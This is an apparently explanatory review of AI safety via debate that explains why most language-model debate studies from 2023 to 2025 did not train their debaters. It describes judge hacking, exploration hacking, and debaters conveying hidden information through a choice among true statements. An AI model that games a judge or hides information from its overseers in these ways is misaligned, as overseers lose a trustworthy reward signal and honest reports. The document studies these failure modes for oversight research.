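# Why most language-model debate research from 2023 to 2025 did not train the debaters

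## What debate proposed and what it means to train a debater

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two copies of a model argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and the training process rewards the winning side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the field that studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Most studies that ran debates between language models from 2023 to 2025 used existing models without training them to debate.

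### The game and the claim behind it

In training from human feedback, a person rates a model's answers. This works as long as the person can recognise a good answer, even one they could not have produced. Irving and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to find. They proposed that a second model point out the flaw and the first model reply, and that the two continue until the dispute reaches something the person can settle.

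Two debaters see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The model learns by self-play, debating a copy of itself, as AlphaZero learned Go. After training, the developer can take the model's answer without holding a debate.

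The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing everything there is to know about either place. If both play well, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

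Irving and colleagues made this precise with an analogy from complexity theory. They replaced the human with a fast algorithm H that checks one statement. H alone can answer only easy questions (the class P). If a model proposes an answer and H checks it, together they can answer questions in NP. When debaters alternate moves, Alice can win if she has a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, she has a further statement x₂, and so on, with H accepting at the end. With polynomially many moves, optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an extremely long time.

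In a debate about how many primes lie below some huge number, Alice states the total and how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half Bob picks until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this claim holds, the best strategy for both debaters would be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that something like gradient descent could find an approximation of that strategy, and that the resulting model would be about as capable as one trained with no safety measures.

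### Why the guarantees concern converged debaters

Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a single debate between untrained models gives no particular reason to believe the answer. Under this scheme, a win is evidence only if the losing side raised every relevant criticism, and debaters have to learn to do that by being trained to win over a long period.

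The formal results for debate also depend on training the debaters. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), alignment by debate requires the debaters to converge to a Nash equilibrium in which both try to help the user. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used untrained debaters in their large study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and acknowledge that theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training on the judge's signal.

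The original theorem also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. They gave protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with no limit. Their definition asks for two properties:

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, the honest debater for yes convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does.
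- Soundness: if the right answer is no, the honest debater for no holds every opponent's chance of convincing the judge to at most s.

Here c is greater than 1/2 and s is less than 1/2. Both properties describe a debater who already plays the honest strategy, but they don't specify how a developer could produce one.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who do not know in advance how the judge decides and learn only from verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. In some cases, judge errors also multiply a learner's mistakes, from d under a perfect judge to on the order of d × k when the judge errs in k rounds. These are worst-case constructions, so they show that convergence can fail but not how often it would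 for a language model.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat convergence as a separate claim that a developer would have to defend. Their sketch, written with a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate in mind, first requires evidence that training reached an approximate global equilibrium. They then argue that play at such an equilibrium is mostly correct, that the error rate stays low in deployment, and that the deployment can tolerate the remaining errors. A flattened reward curve is weak evidence of a global equilibrium, because the model may have settled in a local one. The model may also have avoided trying strategies that training would have reinforced, a failure known as exploration hacking, which Buhl and colleagues concede nobody yet knows how to rule out robustly.

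The 2018 paper describes a related risk. Two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a copy that has gone back to lying.

### How the first experiment produced its debaters

According to *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, language models were too weak at the time to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that the judge did not. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single nonzero pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge then decided which of the two digits the revealed pixels supported better.

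Only the judge was trained in this experiment. It was a small neural network that learned beforehand to recognise digits from random pixels and then stayed fixed. The debaters had no learned weights. They chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations of a game and favours the moves that turn out well. The search ran 10,000 trial continuations per move and used the judge to score where each one ended. Systems such as AlphaGo also use a trained network to suggest promising moves to the search, but here the search started by treating every nonzero pixel as equally promising.

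| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar may change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The gains are large, and much of the benefit comes from making the liar commit in advance. But the search had full access to the judge on the test images, so it stood in for debaters who had learned the game perfectly. The experiment therefore measured how much near-optimal play helps a judge. Irving and colleagues listed whether training can find such play as a separate question and left it open.

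### Formats, gaps and measures

The experimenters told one MNIST debater to lie. This is an example of assigned sides, a format in which each debater is told which answer to defend. The format is convenient for research because it guarantees a disagreement, but it departs from the proposal, where the debaters choose their own answers and nobody has to lie.

The main alternative is the proposer and critic format, in which one model gives its own answer and the other attacks it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may also agree with the proposer. A static critic is one that only follows a prompt while a developer optimises the proposer.

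Researchers test whether having an opponent helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge unopposed. In the common version, the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how an ordinary assistant behaves.

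A judge can be weaker than the debaters because it has less information or because it is a less capable model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created an information gap by giving the debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read, along with a tool for verified quotations. With a capability gap, the debaters and judge see the same material, such as a mathematics problem, but the judge is a weaker model. The difference matters when interpreting results because a debater can close an information gap just by quoting the right passage, whereas with a capability gap the judge has to follow the reasoning.

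Judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict matches the correct answer, is easy to confuse with proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's own answer is correct. If a proposer gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the judge accepts every answer, both measures are 90%, even though the judge has caught none of the errors. Some studies therefore replace plain judge accuracy with statistics that give no credit for accepting everything. Suppose training then raises the proposer to 95 correct answers, but the critic learns to persuade the judge to reject 40 of them, along with the five wrong ones. Proposer accuracy rises to 95%, while judge accuracy falls to 60%. When sides are assigned, proposer accuracy can't be measured because the debater did not choose its answer.

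### Four levels of optimisation

Suppose Alice argues that 1,001 is a prime number and Bob argues that it is not. Bob is right, because 7 × 143 = 1,001. A developer who wants Bob to argue well has roughly four options.

The simplest method is prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer gives the model the rules, its side and the transcript so far, and uses whatever speech it produces. Bob may find the factor 7, or may only say that the number looks composite.

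Best-of-N sampling draws several speeches and keeps the one that scores highest for persuasiveness. Perhaps two of Bob's sixteen attempts mention 7 × 143, and a scoring model picks one of them. Khan and colleagues used N = 16 for their main comparisons and a separate model to predict the judge's preferences. Kenton and colleagues used N = 4 in 2024 and had the debater model select the speech. Bob's speech improves, but the weights do not change, so the model is just as likely to miss the factor on the next question. Selection also cannot supply the factor if none of the sixteen attempts contains it. Critique-and-refinement, where a model rewrites a speech in response to criticism, also leaves the weights unchanged.

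Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the debaters of Khan and colleagues as "trained specifically to be persuasive", but the reported result came from best-of-16 sampling, not training. A study that relies only on prompting or selection is inference-only.

Offline preference training changes the model's weights. The developer pairs the speech that names the factor with a weaker one, marks the first as preferred, and adjusts the model to make similar speeches more probable. Over thousands of questions, the model can learn to look for factors. A common algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO), and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is the best-known case of its use on debaters. But the comparisons come from an earlier version of the model, so training cannot address a new trick until the developer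 collects new comparisons.

In online reinforcement learning, the current model plays out a complete debate, known as a rollout, and the verdict becomes the reward used to update its weights. The updated model then produces the next rollouts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way in the proposer and critic format, with one set of weights for both roles and a weaker, frozen judge. They sampled the judge eight times per debate. If one of the eight votes goes to Alice's claim that 1,001 is prime, Alice receives a reward of 0.125 and Bob receives 0.875. The update makes the false answer less likely and the search for factors more likely.

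The 2018 paper described this last level. It is also the most dangerous, because the same update rewards Bob as much for a false objection that the judge believes as for a true one. Winning through the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

### The central claim in five parts

People often combine five claims when they say that debate "works." Separating them is more useful, because they need different experiments and some could hold while others fail.

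1. Debate helps a judge. The judge reaches the right verdict more often after a debate than alone or after consultancy. Researchers can test this with existing models.
2. Debate helps more as debaters grow more persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's side, averaged over both assignments of sides. They converted win rates to the Elo scale known from chess, where a debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Stronger models and larger values of N allow a test without training, provided they resemble debaters who have trained to win.
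3. Training to win makes a model's own answers more accurate. This requires changed weights, a format in which the model chooses its answer, and a comparison with training against the same judge without an opponent.
4. The gains survive long training. A short run may stop before the model has found the judge's weaknesses. In the intended uses there is no answer key, so, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2026, a developer cannot watch for the moment of peak accuracy and stop there.
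5. The trained model is honest.

Honesty is the hardest of these to define. Buhl and colleagues define it as giving correct answers, which makes it measurable but doesn't distinguish it from accuracy. The hope in 2018 was broader, that both debaters would try to tell the truth throughout. A critic that invents flaws in a correct answer fails that standard, even if the proposer's answers keep improving.

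A debater whose statements are all accurate can still use its choice among acceptable statements to convey something the judge never asked about. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a formal model that a debater can win while doing this, and that the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the small example, Bob can refute Alice with 7 × 143, 11 × 91 or 13 × 77. All three are true and would win, so the verdict does not constrain which one he picks or why.

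## What studies with untrained debaters measured

The table below covers studies of oversight from 2023 to 2025 in which language models argued opposing sides before a judge. The studies come from literature reviews in later debate papers and from a search for others. The list is not exhaustive.

Two of the ten studies trained debaters to win. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) used reinforcement learning, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used DPO. *NYU Debate Training Update* describes preliminary experiments for the DPO project, so it and the DPO paper count as one study.

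Two more studies are borderline cases because they trained models on the verdicts from debates. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models debated whether an answer was right, a weaker model labelled the answer, and the researchers trained a separate student model on the labels. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models that could see an image debated before a judge that could not, and the researchers then fine-tuned the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Both studies used the verdict as a label for the answer, not as a reward for winning the debate.

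The other six studies did not train the debaters for their main experiments. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, compared GPT-4 with human debaters. Two more studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, followed in 2024. In 2025, Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the strength of both judge and debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had human judges assess disputed factual claims, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions.

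| Study | Debaters | Task | Judge | How far the debaters were optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4; people | Questions on a hidden story | People | Prompting |
| Radhakrishnan | Language model at Anthropic | Questions on a hidden story | Trained language model | Reinforcement learning |
| *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | Two auxiliary models | Science questions | Weaker language model | Prompting; labels train a student |
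| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 | Questions on a hidden story | People; language models | Best-of-N up to 16; critique-and-refinement |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Mainly Gemini Pro 1.5 | Nine question sets | Four language models | Best-of-4 |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates* | Llama model | Questions on a hidden story | Fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo | DPO |
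| Engels and colleagues | 13 language models | Four question sets | The same 13 models | Prompting |
| *Debating for Better Reasoning* | Vision-language models | Questions about images | Model that cannot see the image | Prompting, then fine-tuning on verdicts |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment* | GPT-4o | Controversial factual claims | People | Prompting |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* | Language models | Subjective questions | Judge with an opposing persona | Prompting |

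Eight of the ten studies therefore never rewarded a debater for winning. Counting the two borderline studies as training leaves six, still a majority. The majority is smaller in the 2026 literature review by Kenton and colleagues, which names five studies with language-model debaters from these years, two of which trained them. Arcadia Alignment also writes in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, a 2026 research post, that public work "mostly focuses on debate as an evaluation protocol". So it is accurate to say that most of this research did not train the debaters, although some did throughout the period.

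Another line of research uses "debate" to mean several models discussing a question in turn, often settling it by majority vote, as Elasky and colleagues explain. This multi-agent debate aims for a better answer at run time, and no weaker judge has to decide whom to believe. Kenton and colleagues cited a finding by Huang and colleagues (2023) that on reasoning tasks such discussion did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses, but this result has little bearing on debate as oversight.

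### Skilled people against an unskilled model

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment at New York University in 2023. The judge saw a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers. Two debaters who could read the story each defended one answer. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations verified by the software.

The judge could ask for more rounds, but each one cost something. The judge's score was

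log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. A judge who refused to listen and answered "50%" would score −1.

Nineteen people took part, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. People judged every session, including those in which GPT-4 argued. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two.

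GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for people. After the penalty for length, judges of GPT-4 debates scored an average of −1.20, which is worse than a judge would score by ignoring the debate.

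GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Human consultants defending a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest was part of the reason. This is a problem for any test of debate as a safeguard, because an opponent has little to expose if the other side cannot mislead the judge.

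The researchers treated people as more skilled debaters and consultants than GPT-4. On that reading, judge accuracy rises with skill in debate (78% to 84%) and falls with skill in consultancy (80% to 74%). Their error analysis supports this reading. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a better debater would have used. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and a better consultant would hide it more effectively.

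But the results with GPT-4 debaters did not differ significantly from those with human debaters, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill at debate. Michael and colleagues also acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a dishonest strategy strong enough to make debate fail. They wrote that finding such a strategy would take more optimisation pressure on the debaters.

### More persuasive models and the hidden story

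Khan and colleagues kept the hidden stories and replaced the human debaters with better-optimised models. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, using best-of-16 sampling and speeches of at most 150 words. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, naive judges saw only the question and the two answers.

| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
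| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language-model judge with the whole story reached about 92% accuracy, so debate recovered much of the accuracy lost by hiding the text. Human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. When human judges could not question the debaters, keeping only the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% while retaining 65% of the questions.

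Khan and colleagues also tested whether persuasiveness favours the truth, since better debaters might simply be better at arguing either side. They built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement, and entered them in a tournament. Each debater received an overall Elo rating, a rating for defending correct answers and a rating for defending incorrect ones. The gap between the last two gives a way to measure whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the predicted result depends only on this gap. The judge is predicted to be right half the time if there is no gap, and 76% of the time if the gap is 200 points in favour of the correct answer.

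Debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues then ran each debater against itself on a separate set of questions and found that judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. The pattern also held for judges whose preferences were not used to select the speeches. They called this weak evidence that debate would produce truthful information under optimal play.

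Which model a debater used was the best predictor of its rating, ahead of how much selection the researchers had applied. A stronger model also reads a long story better and finds better quotations, so the trend mixes general ability with optimisation for winning, and only the second resembles training. Even the best debaters were far from optimal, since human judges' most common reason for error was a weak argument for the correct side, usually a poor choice of quotation.

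More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but this is not clear evidence for debate, because the low accuracy under consultancy partly reflects the particular judge used. Julian Michael pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that believes the consultant that often scores close to 50% whatever the consultant does.

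Khan and colleagues named two further limits. Their models' training favoured honesty, so the models may have been worse at defending falsehoods than a deceptive model would be. And without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge could not check.

### Nine tasks, and mostly smaller gains

Hiding a text from the judge is an artificial handicap, because a future model will probably exceed its supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what it has read. Kenton and colleagues therefore widened the test in 2024 to nine tasks, with 128 questions per task and about five million model calls in total. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, and the other six hid nothing. Five of those six were text tasks covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used images.

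On the hidden-article tasks, the results matched those of Khan and colleagues. Debate beat consultancy, and it beat having the judge answer without the article, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy. Against the judge simply answering the question alone, the results were mixed:

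- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one.
- GPT-3.5 did better, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.
- Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues regarded the two middle judges as the most informative, because Gemma 7B may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 is as capable as the debaters. For the middle two, the benefit was small or absent. They suggested that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to models whose fine-tuning rewards answering questions directly, and that some training for judges might help.

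Kenton and colleagues also examined what happens when one debater picks its own side, by filtering existing transcripts for cases where the assigned side matched the model's own answer. The judge rejected wrong answers much more often in these debates than in consultancy, but was also somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, and it was lower on the hidden-article tasks. A developer who planned to use the verdicts as rewards might still prefer debate, because consultancy would reward the model's existing mistakes.

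In the result most relevant to training, Kenton and colleagues found that turning off best-of-4 sampling did not substantially lower judge accuracy, even though the sampling had raised the debaters' Elo rating. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference either. They called both findings mildly negative signs for debate as a training method, but noted that trained debaters might learn to make better use of the extra rounds.

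This result does not necessarily contradict Khan and colleagues' finding that optimising for persuasion helps the judge, because the two studies measured different things. Kenton and colleagues held the model fixed and removed the selection step. Khan and colleagues varied both the model and the amount of selection, and did not directly report how N alone affected judge accuracy in debate. When Kenton and colleagues compared different models, they also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was modest and appeared mainly on the hidden-article tasks.

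Together, the two studies support the view that a more capable debater helps a judge who cannot see the text. They give much less support to the view that making a given model more persuasive, which is closer to what debate training would do, helps a judge who can see everything. Differences in method may also explain some of the gap, since best-of-16 is stronger selection than best-of-4.

### Stronger judges, stronger debaters and the choice of measure

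Engels and colleagues systematically varied both the judge and the debaters. They took 20 questions from each of four datasets and gave every model two ratings, one for judging debates correctly and one for misleading judges as a debater. They compared these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better or worse at producing wrong verdicts. On the fourth, judge and debater capability both made little difference. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a good judge can resist very capable debaters. But the result is less favourable than that of Khan and colleagues, who found that stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. One would also expect debater capability to make little difference if none of the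 prompted models, strong or weak, was trying hard to exploit the judge.

Engels and colleagues estimated from their fitted lines that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are rated 400 points above the initial judge, even with the best number of intermediate overseers. This was the highest rate among the four oversight games they studied. It is hardly reassuring, because a judge who flips a coin would succeed in 50% of debates and would almost never win the other games.

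Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), regard judge accuracy as a naive measure. They propose the agent score difference, which is the reward an agent gets for arguing for the true answer minus the reward it gets for arguing for the false one. If a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent defends it, and the false answer 0.5 when the agent defends that instead, the difference in log probability is ln(0.8) − ln(0.5), or about 0.47, so the agent gets a higher reward for defending the true answer. This is closer to what a developer would want to know before training, because it measures whether the reward favors the true answer. However, it measures this only for the arguments the agent makes before training.

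*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested debate on subjective questions. The researchers first recorded what each model believed, then described a judge who held the opposite view. Models tended to choose the side the judge would like, which matters because debaters in the original proposal also choose their own answers. The models were more persuasive when defending their prior beliefs, but their arguments against those beliefs received higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. This difference between persuasiveness and quality appeared even though nobody had trained the models to separate the two.

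### Critics who know more than the judge

Inference-only work continued in 2026 with much stronger models. Elasky and colleagues used the proposer and critic format on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. Their baseline was open consultancy.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for wrong answers with one for right answers, so a judge who accepts everything does badly. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of wrong answers the judge rejects with the share of its rejections that are correct.

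| Debaters | Judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

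In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For instance, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge would work through the program on that input. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting wrong answers. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the objection as if it were evidence.

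Judges in the three successful pairings improved mostly by endorsing 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, while rejecting about as many right answers as before. This is the more valuable kind of improvement for a reward signal, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to repeat it. Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so almost all of the benefit came from a single critique.

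This condition may explain the mixed results of 2024, although Elasky and colleagues did not claim to reconcile the earlier studies. A debater who can read a hidden story nearly always knows more than the judge. When the debater and judge see the same question, any advantage has to come from ability, and it may be too small to matter.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the result differently in their forum post *When does debate help a weak judge?*, writing that debate helped when the judge was above a capability threshold. The table is compatible with that too, since the judge that benefited on code was also the strongest of the three code judges, and the logic puzzles are so much harder that they can't be compared directly. A commenter on the post objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an adversary,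 and the researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. The gains they measured may therefore be poor evidence about a critic whose reward depends on defeating the proposer.

### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) directly compared human judges with weaker AI models. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The five experiments had 507 human participants, who were not experts. About half began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

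In the basic debate experiment, human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and ended only about eight points above guessing. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

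Results varied across model judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The paper's title draws a sharper contrast than these data support. Several of the model judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less room to improve than people who started near 41%. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief, their starting accuracy fell to about 50%. Debate then produced significant gains of ten points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models still did not benefit. The effect of a debate seems to depend heavily on the particular judge. Since debate training runs have used model judges, a good result with people does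 not show that the reward in such a run would be accurate.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 68 debates about detective mysteries and built in rhetorical tricks such as anchoring and sheer length. They found that such tricks can sway human judges, which leaves an opening for judge hacking. Because the researchers chose the tricks, the experiment does not show how readily a debater trained to win would find them.

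### What frozen weights leave out

Researchers can use existing models to test whether debate helps a judge. So far, it has helped fairly reliably when the debaters can see a text that the judge cannot. When everyone sees the same material, it has helped some judges and not others.

Researchers can also use existing models to test whether more persuasive debaters lead to better verdicts, but only over the range of persuasiveness that prompting and sampling can reach. If a dishonest argument that fools the judge turns up once in ten thousand attempts, these experiments will almost never include it, but training could make it common after it turned up once.

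A judge's average accuracy with untrained debaters reveals little about what would happen in training. Suppose two judges are each right in 76% of debates. The first judge's errors are scattered at random, so a debater has little to learn from them. The second judge's errors all come from one kind of misleading argument, which current models happen to use in about a quarter of debates. During training, the second judge would reward that argument every time it appeared, so the debaters would use it more and the judge's accuracy would fall. An inference-only study that reports only average accuracy cannot distinguish the two judges.

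Disappointing results with untrained debaters are also hard to generalize to trained ones. Extra rounds and rebuttals added little in these experiments, but no one had rewarded the models for using rebuttals well. Elasky and colleagues state that they did not study the value of rebuttals during training.

Researchers who don't train the debaters cannot learn whether training a model to win debates makes its own answers more accurate, or whether the gains last through a long training run. They also learn little about whether debate produces honesty, because the models had already been trained to be honest by other means, and most of the experiments told one of them to argue for something false.

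## What researchers said about their choice

The researchers who ran inference-only studies knew they were not testing debate as a training method, and several said so. They explained that they had not trained their debaters yet because training was slow and expensive, and they wanted to try debate with existing models first. Some thought that best-of-N sampling already gave a fair preview of training. Many of the available models also debated or judged badly. Limited access to model weights probably mattered too, but the evidence for that is indirect and comes from the models the researchers used and the help they acknowledged.

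### Inference before training

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives the clearest account of the order of work. Ansh Radhakrishnan wanted to know whether models at the level of Anthropic's Claude 2 were good enough for research on debate. The plan was to choose a task, work out what to do differently from earlier attempts, and then run inference-only experiments. Radhakrishnan would train the debater with reinforcement learning only if those experiments succeeded, and would then train the debater and judge in parallel. The inference-only stage was meant to reduce the risk of the training runs, which Radhakrishnan described as "expensive and time-consuming".

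At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan set three conditions for moving from inference-only experiments to training. The model had to produce reasonable arguments for both answers, without refusing to defend the wrong one. Its Elo rating had to rise steadily as N increased. A judge who read the arguments also had to outperform a judge who saw only the question and the two answers, even if the second judge could reason step by step. The experiments gave roughly the results Radhakrishnan had hoped for, and the project went on to training.

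In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also argued that it was sensible to check how debate behaves at inference before using it for training. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence about debate as a training method, even though they cared about the behaviour that training would eventually produce.

Researchers normally try a method on existing models before training any for it, and this works well when either result would be informative. With debate, a good result was a reason to go on to training, but a bad result was hard to interpret. When debate gave judges little help on tasks where nothing was hidden from them, Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were unused to judging debates, and remained optimistic. Khan and colleagues spent a few weeks on debates in which the judge could see everything, and found no benefit, before settling on stories hidden from the judge. One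 of them later wrote in an online discussion that these failures were not strong evidence, and pointed out that the team had not trained anything. If failures without training are weak evidence about what training would do, they are also a poor reason to put it off.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in

These researchers chose best-of-N sampling because, like reinforcement learning, it favours arguments that the judge rates highly. Radhakrishnan selected the sample that made the judge most confident in the debater's assigned answer, intending this to approximate the self-play objective.

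The approximation was loose in one respect. While choosing a speech, Radhakrishnan replaced the opponent's argument with a placeholder sentence that only asserted the other answer, so the winning sample was the one that did best against an opponent with no argument. Generating N speeches for each side and keeping those that won most often would have matched self-play more closely. With N = 16, however, that requires judging up to 256 pairings per question, compared with 32 judgements for both sides using the placeholder. Radhakrishnan reported that the shortcut worked well in practice. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues dropped the placeholder and had a model compare the speeches directly, which they considered more principled.

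Readers disagreed about how much could be shown without training the debaters. When Khan and colleagues announced their paper on a forum, one reader had expected "more persuasive" to mean that the researchers had used gradients from the judge to improve the debaters. The reader wrote that the result "generalizes much less far than I expected" because the optimisation took place only at inference.

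One author disagreed and called best-of-N "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning". Another, more cautious reply from the authors' side described it as a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of training, but added that real training would apply much more optimisation pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings. The reader accepted the paper's use of "persuasive" but still thought the optimisation was weak.

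The cautious version is easier to defend because choosing from 16 samples can make an argument at most 16 times as common as before, while repeated training updates have no such limit. Experiments that compare the two methods directly would be needed to show whether they give the same results below that limit.

### Models that could not debate or judge well enough

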